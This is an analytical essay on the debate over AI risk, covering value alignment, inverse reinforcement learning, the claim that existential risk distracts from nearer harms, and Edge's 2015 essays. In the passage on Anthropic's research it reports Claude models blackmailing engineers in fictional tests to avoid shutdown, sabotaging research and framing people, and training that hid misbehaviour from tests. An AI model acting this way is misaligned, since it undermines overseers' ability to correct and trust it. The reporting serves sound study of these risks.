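Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, was much less hopeful. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took his title from Bostrom's name for the task of building superintelligences that want good outcomes. He answered people who expect a superintelligence to work out good goals for itself with an argument from Hume:

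1. Facts about how the world is do not settle how it ought to be.
2. So a machine's preferences contain information that is missing from its beliefs about the world.
3. For any machine that prefers a happy civilisation to a galaxy of paperclips, a slightly different machine could have the opposite preference.
4. So intelligence alone won't give a machine good preferences, and its designers have to provide them or a framework for finding them.

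He did not think that designers could simply type in good preferences. His example is an AI that learns from pictures, labelled as valuable by its makers, of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile and the method seems to work, but once it is clever enough, it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Hume's argument seems right, but like the orthogonality thesis it only shows that a clever machine could have bad values. How likely this is depends on how designers train it. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that early test results look good whether the machine has learned to value happiness or smiles. He thought we might have to get the machine's values right on the first try, and he called the problem "extremely unsolved", with no full solution even in principle.

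Dirk Helbing, a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, suggested on *Edge.org* that it might be better to let machines "evolve their own, superior ethics" than to have people choose their values. If machines followed our principles of "self-regarding optimization", he wrote, we could not overcome crime, conflict and war. He expected machines to learn that it is good to cooperate, consider others and protect diversity.

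Helbing had a point about human principles. In later slides on MIRI's website, Russell added "nasty" to his list of human failings, and a machine that copied everything people do would copy the nastiness too. But Helbing called the machines' ethics superior because he expected less crime and war, which is a human standard. If the machines evolved an ethics that had no place for us, he would presumably not call it superior. Evolution favours cooperation only where cooperating helps a trait spread. Yudkowsky was also willing to let an AI do its own moral reasoning, but he thought people had to define the framework first.

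### Teaching, rating and writing it down

Russell and three colleagues soon revised the idea of learning by watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that expects to be taught will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each,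 worth 50. Efficient behaviour can therefore teach the robot badly, which is a problem if the robot assumes that people always act efficiently.

These games were hard to solve. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), nobody had yet solved one in which a human and a robot cook a meal together. The paper's method made computing exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster, but cooking a meal involves only a small part of what people value.

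Companies mostly took a different approach, training systems on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an early version. The system acts, people compare pairs of short clips of what it did, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The system then trains on that reward function, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to behave optimally or write down the reward function, but the raters have to recognise good behaviour.

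Training of this kind can also fail to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Such training had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that uses tools.

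Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that an earlier version of Claude's constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails, while the current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), leaves more to Claude's judgment.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

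| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives good reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the larger set of examples with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in it only discusses someone else's problem with them. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

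Training on cases like the test also made misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much better. It improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's worry about early results that look good. Training on the advice gave better audit results, which counts against his pessimism, but Anthropic was testing its own models and methods.

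In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that had read about different values came out of identical alignment training with different values. A model can therefore learn different lessons from the same examples of good behaviour, depending on what it has already been taught about the reasons for them. Written principles help to supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought could not come from observation.

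### What anyone has proved

Researchers have proved some results about learning values, but much less than Russell's word "provably" suggests. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) gave what they believed was the first formal guarantee for an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. With enough observations, the algorithm very probably finds a reward function under which the observed person's behaviour is optimal. The number of observations needed grows roughly as n² × log(nk), where n is the number of situations and k the number of possible actions. With five actions, going from 10 situations to 100 takes about 160 times as many observations.

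The guarantee assumes that the person behaves optimally and that no alternative is equally good. Even then, the robot may not learn the right reward function. In the coffee example, values of 10 for coffee and 4 for tea would satisfy the theorem just as 10 and 8.5 would, so a robot could badly underestimate how much its owner likes tea.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best play in their game depends only on the current situation and the robot's beliefs about the human's rewards. They also proved that a human who acts as if the robot weren't there is not, in general, teaching it well. But the robot in the game already has the goal of maximising the human's rewards and only has to find out what they are, whereas Yudkowsky asked how to give a machine that goal. The game also has only one human, and the paper leaves groups with competing aims to later work.

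None of these theorems covers a language model, whose values nobody can yet determine from its billions of weights. Russell seems to have known he was asking for a lot. In the slides for his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he proposed "Provably* beneficial* AI", with an asterisk on each of the first two words, and then wrote "Yes, but how?"

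## Whether fear of superintelligence distracts from nearer dangers

Russell wanted researchers to work on the goals of machines, while Lanier thought the software was the wrong place to look for danger. Late in his talk, Lanier imagined a cheap little drone that anyone can 3D-print and that flies around killing people. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print the drones and send them out to kill at random, so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI takes over 3D printers and does the same thing.

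Lanier thought it made no difference whether AI or even a random process controlled the drones, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", meaning the part of a system that acts on the physical world. We would still have the drones, he argued, even if we could prevent AI from ever existing. He called the focus on autonomous algorithms "a massive misdirection". In his view, society has to find a way to stop people from doing harm with such devices, and the technology world avoided that uncomfortable political problem by fantasising about AI.

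In a footnote to MIRI's reply, Muehlhauser said this was like claiming that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence. A chimpanzee has hands too, but people used theirs to make spears and eventually drones.

### Changing the thought experiment

Lanier's comparison works because he assumed that the AI does the same thing as the teenagers. If two attackers behave identically, it doesn't matter which is cleverer. But that assumption is much less plausible once somebody fights back.

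Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drones a day reach their targets in a city. After 10 days the police find a countermeasure that stops 90 per cent of them. It works until the attacker finds a way round it, and then the police need another 10 days to find a new one.

| Attacker | Time to get round a countermeasure | Drones getting through per day, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Random process | Never | 10 |
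| Teenagers | 30 days | About 33 |
| Very capable AI | 1 day | About 92 |

The drone is the same in every row, but the AI gets about nine times as many through as the random process. Lanier could correctly reply that all three figures would be zero if nobody could print the drone. That is a good reason to control dangerous devices, but it doesn't justify ignoring who or what is using them.

An attacker may also start with no device of its own. Lanier's AI had to take over other people's printers before it could hurt anyone, so it must have been good at acquiring actuators. Rules about who may buy a drone do little against an attacker that steals one. A program can also supply the idea for a weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to propose thousands of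 potential chemical weapons. Somebody would still have to make the chemicals, which supports Lanier's argument, but the program provided something dangerous that wasn't an actuator.

Software can cause harm without a weapon. The trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital only sent orders, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 only sent data. If we counted a network connection as an actuator, Lanier's advice to control actuators would apply to nearly every computer.

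His practical judgment has held up better than his argument. He said in 2014 that no algorithm was yet good enough to run a drone campaign, and that people could cause the same problem without one. Cheap drones have since killed many people in the war in Ukraine, and people fly most of them.

### Authority beyond competence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought the alarm was a distraction, but from a different problem. In *The Singularity*, his answer to Edge's 2015 question, he compared the machine takeover to an urban legend. He feared that people were about to hand over control of civilisation to "artificial agents that can't think".

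Dennett thought this would happen gradually, because each step makes sense when we take it. Nobody does long sums by hand when there is a calculator, and a navigation system keeps track of where you are better than you do. If IBM's Watson turns out to diagnose illnesses better than doctors, a doctor who overrules it will be risking a malpractice suit. He saw nothing wrong with this so long as we don't delude ourselves about what the machines understand or lose our own skills.

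He was not confident that we would manage either. People had credited even Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot, with understanding. And he thought people already depended so much on the internet that, if it crashed, panic could destroy society in a few days.

To illustrate the worry about skills with invented figures, suppose that doctors working alone misdiagnose 10 patients in 100, while a machine misdiagnoses 5. Doctors who rely on the machine get out of practice, and misdiagnose 30 in 100 when it breaks down. Patients are still better off on average unless the machine is out of order more than a fifth of the time. The loss of skill is therefore a poor reason to refuse the machine, but it is worrying if every hospital uses the same one, because a single fault could leave them all with out-of-practice doctors on the same day.

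Misplaced trust is now easy to document. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real.

Dennett's description of machines as "basically clueless" fits today's models less well. But people have more reason to hand over decisions as machines improve, so the problem he described may remain. A machine with bad goals would also be much more dangerous if people had already put it in charge and forgotten how to manage without it. Anyone worried about superintelligence therefore has reason to support Dennett's precautions.

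### Leaving familiar ground

To avoid giving a machine too much authority, we need to know where its competence ends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, explained why even its builders may not know. They described a program that looks at millions of past applications for small consumer loans, all in the same format, and learns which ones a lender should have granted. It does this better than people could, but it has a narrow "comfort zone", which is hard to describe and easy to leave. If the lender gives it the histories of a few thousand businesses instead, it soon struggles because it has far fewer examples and each is more complicated.

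Kleinberg and Mullainathan thought nobody could give a satisfying answer to an executive who asked whether a loan-approval program that works well in the United Kingdom would also work in Brazil. More tests on British loans wouldn't help. If the program has learned that British applicants who have lived at one address for years usually repay, and that doesn't hold in Brazil, it will approve the wrong people there, though its output may look normal. The lender will discover the bad loans when borrowers stop paying, perhaps years later, but it won't find out which of the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

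Those borrowers have a problem even when the program handles familiar cases. If they ask how to improve next year's application, the only answer is, roughly, to make it look more like one that succeeded.

The American property company Zillow made a mistake like the executive's when it bought houses at prices based partly on an algorithm's forecasts. It already owned the houses by 2021, when it said that prices had proved much less predictable than it expected and closed the business after losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

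AI safety researchers ran into the same difficulty when Anthropic's chat-based safety training did not carry over to agents. A reliable way to detect when a system is in a situation it cannot handle would help both a bank and someone trying to control a superintelligence.

### What a digital trail gives away

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worried that AI would let some people see what others want to hide. In Edge's *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, he pointed out that people have always observed each other with much the same eyes and brains, so anyone trying to hide something has had a fair chance. A gay man could choose whether to wear an "Out and Proud" T-shirt. Now everyone leaves a digital trail, and AI systems can infer private traits from it. Citing research by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, Anderson wrote that it takes, on average, only four Facebook "likes"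 to tell whether someone is straight or gay.

He compared the situation to a forest where every animal sees in black and white until a predator arrives that sees in colour. Half of the animals' camouflage then stops working, and they don't know which half.

The claim about "likes" needs some care, because a program that classifies most people correctly can still be wrong about most of the men it labels as gay. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 men are gay, and a program classifies 90 per cent of gay men and 90 per cent of straight men correctly. It will label 45 gay men and 95 straight men as gay, so about two thirds of the men with that label are straight. An advertiser can tolerate that many errors. They make the program less accurate than Anderson suggested, but it is just as frightening, because all 140 men are in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

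Anderson then asked who would have these tools. If a policeman's glasses can display your arrest record, can yours display brutality complaints against him? In *The Threat*, a later talk for Edge, Anderson warned that increasingly capable systems were open to governments, big business and advertising networks but not to everyone.

The best-known case since then is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to profile voters. The profiles probably did not change many votes, but the users did not know that anyone was making them.

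### How to deter a machine

A machine had already broken the law by the time Edge asked its question. In *When Thinking Machines Break The Law*, Schneier (2015) described a program, made by two Swiss artists as an art project, that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on a random item from an anonymous online black market. Most of its purchases were harmless things such as trainers, but it also bought ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. The program could act only by spending its budget, and other people packed and posted the drugs. When Schneier, a Harvard security expert, reposted the essay on his blog, he added that the bot was "under arrest".

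The joke illustrates his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The law mostly works by punishing offenders after the fact, which deters other people.
2. Punishment deters only those who mind it.
3. A machine feels no shame, and a fine or a prison sentence may mean nothing to it.
4. So the law will fail to deter machines that act on their own.

Schneier compared such machines to suicide terrorists, who don't care what happens to them afterwards. He added that threatening a machine with execution would have no effect unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

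Omohundro would have disagreed about the execution, since he expected most machines to avoid being switched off. The threat might therefore influence a machine, but the machine could hide the crime, as people do, instead of not committing it.

Several readers of the blog had a simpler answer, which was to punish the owner. One wrote that if a cat bites someone, the owner can't escape responsibility by saying that the cat doesn't follow orders. Another traced the principle to the Torah's rules about dangerous animals. A third argued that liability should fall on whoever deploys the machine, since that person has the last clear chance to prevent the harm.

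This seems right for the shopping bot and for most machines, but it works badly when the possible damage is greater than everything the owner has. Suppose a company can earn $10 million by releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so nobody should release it. But a company worth only $200 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 million and it expects to profit from the release. The argument is weaker still for extinction, because no court would be left. Schneier's problem is therefore manageable for small crimes but becomes serious as machines become capable of larger ones.

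### A few people in control

If we hold owners responsible, it matters who they are. In *The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here*, the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland (2015) argued that phones, credit cards and satellites were already collecting information for a kind of worldwide AI. He counted laws and bureaucracies as part of it too, since a law specifies a procedure and officials carry it out. He feared that a small group could use this system to control what huge numbers of people think and do, perhaps without their noticing. His examples were China's Great Firewall, the US National Security Agency and the two main American political parties.

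But Pentland did not want to stop. He thought the old system of politicians and lawyers was failing to deal with problems that threatened everyone, and that refusing to build a better one would be a vote for "a more violent, sick world". He proposed giving control to a large and varied group of people.

The software designer Kai Krause was blunter on Edge, calling the idea of a single machine overtaking humanity "laughable" and saying the real danger would be "quite human". He cited the businesses that were licensing AI, including insurers, drug companies, energy multinationals and the military. Krause didn't explain how this would go wrong, but a passage from Joscha Bach's essay, excerpted by MIRI, suggests an answer. Bach expected machines to have the motives of the organisations that use them, at least at first.

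That would remove an old check on power. A government that wants to do something terrible needs soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse, but it wouldn't need them if machines could do their work. Here, solving the distant danger would make the near one worse, because a machine that always does what its owner wants would solve the problem of control but would also do whatever a tyrant wanted. Value alignment in Russell's sense, which takes account of everybody's values, would help with both dangers, but it is harder to achieve and an owner may not want it.

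Experts now take overreliance on AI seriously, though other risks worry them more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent) and centralisation of power second (23.5 per cent). There was no consensus, since even the top risk got only a little more than twice the 12.5 per cent that each would have got if the choices had been spread evenly. Overreliance and unsafe use, which is close to Dennett's worry, came eighth, and only twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own areas.

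### What the distraction claim needs

All of these dangers could be real, and more urgent than superintelligence, without superintelligence distracting anyone from them. The claim that it does needs more:

1. People have a limited amount of attention, money and political effort to spend on the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes some of it away from nearer dangers.
3. This loss does more harm than the talk does good.
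4. So people should talk about superintelligence less.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because the total can grow. Imagine a regulator with 100 staff working on nearer dangers. If it moves 20 of them to superintelligence, 80 are left on the nearer dangers. But if alarm about superintelligence leads the government to pay for 200 staff, and 50 of them work on superintelligence, 150 can work on the nearer dangers. Lanier and Dennett asserted that fear of superintelligence was a distraction, but neither gave any evidence about which of these was happening.

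The claim became much more common after ChatGPT. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A newer version concerns companies' motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette companies answered evidence against smoking in the 1950s by asking for more research. He argues that big AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. This works if politicians spend their time on something else, even if the public still cares about present harms.

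### Experiments on readers

The simplest version of the claim is that people who read about extinction will care less about harms happening now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

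The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. The first experiment took place in February 2024, the second in May and the third in June.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
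| How likely immediate harms are | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would, on average, look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

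The only figure that supports the distraction claim is a 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. The fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. But every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than catastrophe.

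This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a reader can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but a minister has to divide limited time between them. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract from nearer dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the scenarios described. They found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. If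 they are right, campaigners against superintelligence may need to talk about nearer harms to get people to listen at all.

### Money and laws

Critics blame talk of existential risk for four effects in governments and companies: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that the talk causes any of them. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.

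Their best example is from California, where the governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These cases show that politicians can act on present harms while people argue about existential ones. But politicians might have done more without that argument, and the vetoed bill must have taken up some legislators' time.

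Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about that risk, but readers can check their argument without trusting them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make already documented harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but the effect on institutions, including funding, expertise and regulation, is an open question.

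Some work addresses both nearer dangers and superintelligence. Early in 2015 IWB Blog described an essay in which Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research laboratory, named three risks of AI: software errors, cyberattacks and instructions that a machine follows too literally, as when someone tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. They included out-of-control superintelligence in that third category. They wanted machines that would stop and ask people for directions when necessary, which would help with both the car and superintelligence. Much of the money spent on that problem therefore can't sensibly be counted as diverted from one danger to the other.

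## How opinion was spread and how it moved

Lanier and Dennett called the fear of superintelligence a distraction, while Russell and Tallinn wanted researchers to start work on the danger. To find out how common such views were, two researchers at NIRA, a policy research institute in Tokyo, sorted the answers of 192 contributors to Edge's 2015 question. In *AIをどう見るか* ("How should we see AI?"), Kumon and Hagi (2016) hoped to draw Japan into a debate that they thought it was watching but not joining.

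### How many people answered

Published counts of the responses differ. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182 at the start and 186 at the end. Edge's own page also gives 186. Maria Popova, a contributor who reviewed the book for The Marginalian (2015), gives 192.

The list of names on Edge has 187 entries but covers 192 people, because three entries are pairs of co-authors and one is the three founders of DeepMind. The last entry is Katinka Matson, an artist and co-founder of Edge, whose picture of a dahlia heads the page. If Edge did not count her contribution as an essay, that would explain the figure of 186. The figure of 182 may be an early count or a mistake.

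### Sorting the essays by four questions

Kumon and Hagi's team divided the essays among themselves. They asked what kind of AI each author had in mind, whether it would be built, whether its effects would be good or bad, and what people should do about it. Then they met several times to settle the classification.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What kind of AI? | Good at particular tasks 26%, human-level 37%, beyond human 15%, other 23% |
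| Will it be built? | Yes 56%, only after a long time or merely assumed 16%, no 17%, other 11% |
| What will it do to society? | Good 35%, neither good nor bad 24%, bad 13%, other 28% |
| What should we do? | Promote it 34%, be careful 31%, resist it or other 35% |

Optimists therefore outnumbered pessimists by nearly three to one, but a German notice that Edge reprints in *Edge in the News* describes the essays as equally pessimistic and optimistic.

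If we take the most popular answer to each question, the typical contributor expected human-level AI, thought it would be good and wanted to promote it. But the most common combination of all four answers began with AI for particular tasks. Nineteen people held that combination, compared with 16 for the one that began with human-level AI. This can happen because the people who imagined human-level AI disagreed more about the other questions. Kumon and Hagi concluded that governments may end up with an incoherent policy if they follow the majority on each question separately. Their conclusion is sound, although the example rests on a difference of only three people.

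The kind of AI people imagined mattered less to their attitude than Kumon and Hagi had expected. Every group included optimists and cautious people, although those who imagined AI beyond human level were most often cautious (44 per cent). AI specialists and people from the technology business tended to imagine stronger AI than the others and to be more positive about it. Kumon and Hagi suggest that this is because AI is a source of business for them. The specialists may also have known more, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

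### What the percentages leave out

The 56 per cent who said yes to the second question meant different things by AI. Norvig was thinking of the tools he already worked with and Bostrom of superintelligence, but both were counted as expecting AI to arrive. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many contributors expected human-level AI.

Kumon and Hagi also counted anyone who worked in several fields once for each field, so their percentages are based on 219 entries rather than 192 people. About 77 entries were optimistic. These could belong to as few as 50 people or as many as 77, so the share of optimistic contributors could be anything from 26 to 40 per cent.

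Some of the classifications are hard to accept. Pinker had joked that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and Kumon and Hagi recorded this as his forecast. They put Tallinn among those who thought AI would be neither good nor bad, next to a summary of his essay that says humanity could die out. They classified Omohundro as an optimist because he thought the laws of physics and mathematics would keep AI controllable. But he also expected most systems to pursue harmful subgoals unless people designed them carefully, and a reader who gave that more weight would have classified him as cautious.

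Kumon and Hagi acknowledge that they did not check their decisions with the authors. When an essay did not address a question, they inferred the author's answer from its general drift. They give no figure for how often two readers of the same essay agreed, so nobody can tell how much another team's table would differ.

Kumon and Hagi did not think the majority should decide the matter. They argued that a minority's warning deserves attention when the possible damage is irreversible. The minority included Bostrom, Rees, Tallinn, Tegmark and the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

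### The 32 computer professionals

Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked out the 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers and published unsorted excerpts about what machines might want and what might happen as a result. The table sorts them by what each author says about danger.

| What the author says | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of machines, and should take precautions against it | 7 | Bongard, Dietterich, Hillis, Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn, Yudkowsky |
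| The danger to worry about is nearer, such as surveillance, concentrated power, misplaced trust or machines that break the law | 6 | Anderson, Bach, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Krause, Pentland, Schneier |
| AI needs the same care as other powerful technologies | 4 | Gershenfeld, Hassabis and his co-founders, Norvig, Poggio |
| There is no good reason to fear it | 3 | Brooks, Kosko, Schank |
| People and machines will probably get on well | 6 | Draves, Helbing, O'Reilly, Rafaeli, Sejnowski, Wissner-Gross |
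| The essay is mainly about something else | 6 | Brian Christian, Gelernter, Hearst, Lloyd, Martin, Shanahan |

Several of these placements are debatable. Dietterich could go in the third group, because he thought engineers could easily limit a machine's resources, and Bach could go in the first, because he expected machines that perfect themselves. But moving a few people would not change the overall finding that worry about losing control and outright dismissal of that worry were both minority views among the computer professionals.

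Four of the seven people in the first group had ties to MIRI. Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn advised it, and Yudkowsky worked there. They may have joined because they were already worried, so the connection doesn't discredit them, but it would be a mistake to count their views as four independent conclusions.

The hopeful group often relied on comparisons. The software artist Scott Draves pointed out that when a new stage of evolution appeared, such as cells with a nucleus or animals with brains, the older forms of life remained and the new ones worked with them. He expected people and computers to live in a similar symbiosis. His comparison includes only survivors, such as bacteria. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and some died out because a newer species was better at getting what both needed.

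Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, imagined that people might be to a global AI what gut microbes are to us. We would die without those microbes, so the comparison is reassuring only if the AI keeps needing us too.

Terrence Sejnowski, who studies the brain with computer models, predicted that machines would make people smarter in many fields, as they had in chess. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people kept playing and got better by practising against programs, and talented children in small towns could now compete with players from the big chess centres. The example supports his prediction, but it also supports the worriers' claim that people can fall permanently behind, because the best human player still has no chance against a good program.

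Tomaso Poggio of MIT argued that a superhuman machine would not appear suddenly, because intelligence is a collection of solutions to separate problems, which researchers would solve one at a time. He still wanted safety rules and perhaps an independent international body to monitor the risk from all the solutions combined. His view fitted the AI of 2015 better than today's, since a single language model now learns many abilities from the same training.

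Roger Schank, who had spent decades on programs that understand stories, was the least worried. He thought the first use for a machine that could walk and talk would be as a household robot, and that nobody would have any reason to give it the needs that make human servants form unions. He was probably right that nobody would give machines such needs on purpose, but that doesn't answer Omohundro, who expected machines to acquire them as a means to whatever goal they had.

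### The ends of the range

Some of the most definite answers came from people outside computing. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary matter can have general intelligence, because the "salty porridge" in our heads has it.
2. There is no reason to think a sufficiently advanced computer couldn't have it too.
3. To get there, we only need to keep making better computers.
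4. We will keep making them unless we destroy ourselves.

Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, concluded that machines with superhuman intelligence are increasingly likely. The first two steps of his argument are hard to dispute, but they only show that such machines are possible. Brooks would have disputed the third, since faster computers may not help until somebody has the right ideas.

He had come to the subject recently. In a recording transcribed as *Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls being used to hearing that nothing very scary would happen for 50 to 100 years. Then he went to a conference where the people trying to build AI safely thought that five to ten years could bring alarming progress. When he got home, Edge's question had already arrived.

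The physicist Max Tegmark also wrote about a conference. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had just brought AI researchers together to discuss the field's future. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that ill-informed views were drowning out calls for sober research, and listed eight:

- journalists' scaremongering, with a picture of an armed robot in every article;
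- superintelligence is impossible;
- it won't happen in our lifetime;
- machines can't control people;
- machines don't have goals;
- AI isn't intrinsically malevolent;
- people deserve to be replaced;
- the people who worry don't understand computers.

He accepted the sixth but thought it beside the point. We don't hate ants, he wrote, but if we want to build a hydroelectric dam and an anthill is in the way, that is too bad for the ants. He replied to the fourth that we control tigers because we are smarter, and might lose control if something became smarter than us.

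His reply to the third is weaker. He reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference gave better than even odds of human-level machines in our lifetime, but people who attend a meeting about the dangers of AI are more likely than their colleagues to expect such machines. His list also leaves out the better objections other contributors were making at the time, including Brooks's distinction between performance and competence and Dietterich's proposal to limit resources.

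The cosmologist Martin Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought people disagreed about when machines would surpass us, not whether they would. Even cautious people expected it within centuries, he wrote, which is a very short time compared with the billions of years ahead. He argued that organic brains may be close to their limits while computers are not, and that machines would be better suited to space than we are. He concluded that machines will do nearly all the thinking that ever happens, and that human thought will have been a brief precursor to it.

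He was right that many contributors differed mainly about when thinking machines would arrive, but some denied that they ever would. In an answer to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, the philosopher Noga Arikha wrote that human thinking depends on a living body and its emotions, which she did not believe anyone could replicate. Others expected thinking machines but denied that they would be dangerous. The biologist Mark Pagel argued on Edge that AI will not end the human race because only things that want to stay alive have self-interest, and computers don't mind being switched off.

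Freeman Dyson's three sentences are at the sceptical end of the debate. He doubted that thinking machines were coming. If he was wrong, he said, his own thoughts were irrelevant, and if he was right, the whole question was irrelevant. It is a good joke, but the two halves don't match, because if Dyson was wrong, the question would matter a great deal, even though his thoughts might not.

Bostrom thought nearly everyone was too quick to form an opinion, because people tend to turn a complicated new idea into a familiar cliché. He recommended spreading the probability of superintelligence over a wide range of dates, and allowed that there might be an easy solution or that things might turn out well without one. That made him less certain than Harris or Dyson. Haste may also explain some comments in the 2014 exchange, since Bostrom's book had been out for only a few months and MIRI suspected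 that some of the people discussing it hadn't had time to read it.

### Why the essays are not a survey of experts

Brockman asked people he knew, rather than drawing a probability sample as a pollster would. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, in an account in *Edge in the News*, says that Brockman sends his question to about 200 thinkers each year. When Gopnik wrote about the essays in a newspaper, she disclosed that Brockman was her agent. Sheizaf Rafaeli, another contributor, described many of the others as close friends of Brockman's, and one reviewer called them his "friends and clients".

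If Livio's figure is right, nearly everybody replied, unlike in the survey of AI scientists, which most of those asked did not answer. The problem with the essays is the list of people Brockman chose to ask. A literary agent's friends are likely to write well and have books to sell, and a striking opinion helps with both. By Kumon and Hagi's count, only 23 of the 219 entries were for AI specialists, while 76 were for natural scientists and 68 for people in the humanities and social sciences.

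The contributors wrote without seeing each other's essays, so none could copy another or soften a view to fit in. But their opinions weren't fully independent, because Brockman had pointed all of them to Hawking's warning and Bostrom's "superintelligence", and several had been part of the same small circle of institutes and meetings.

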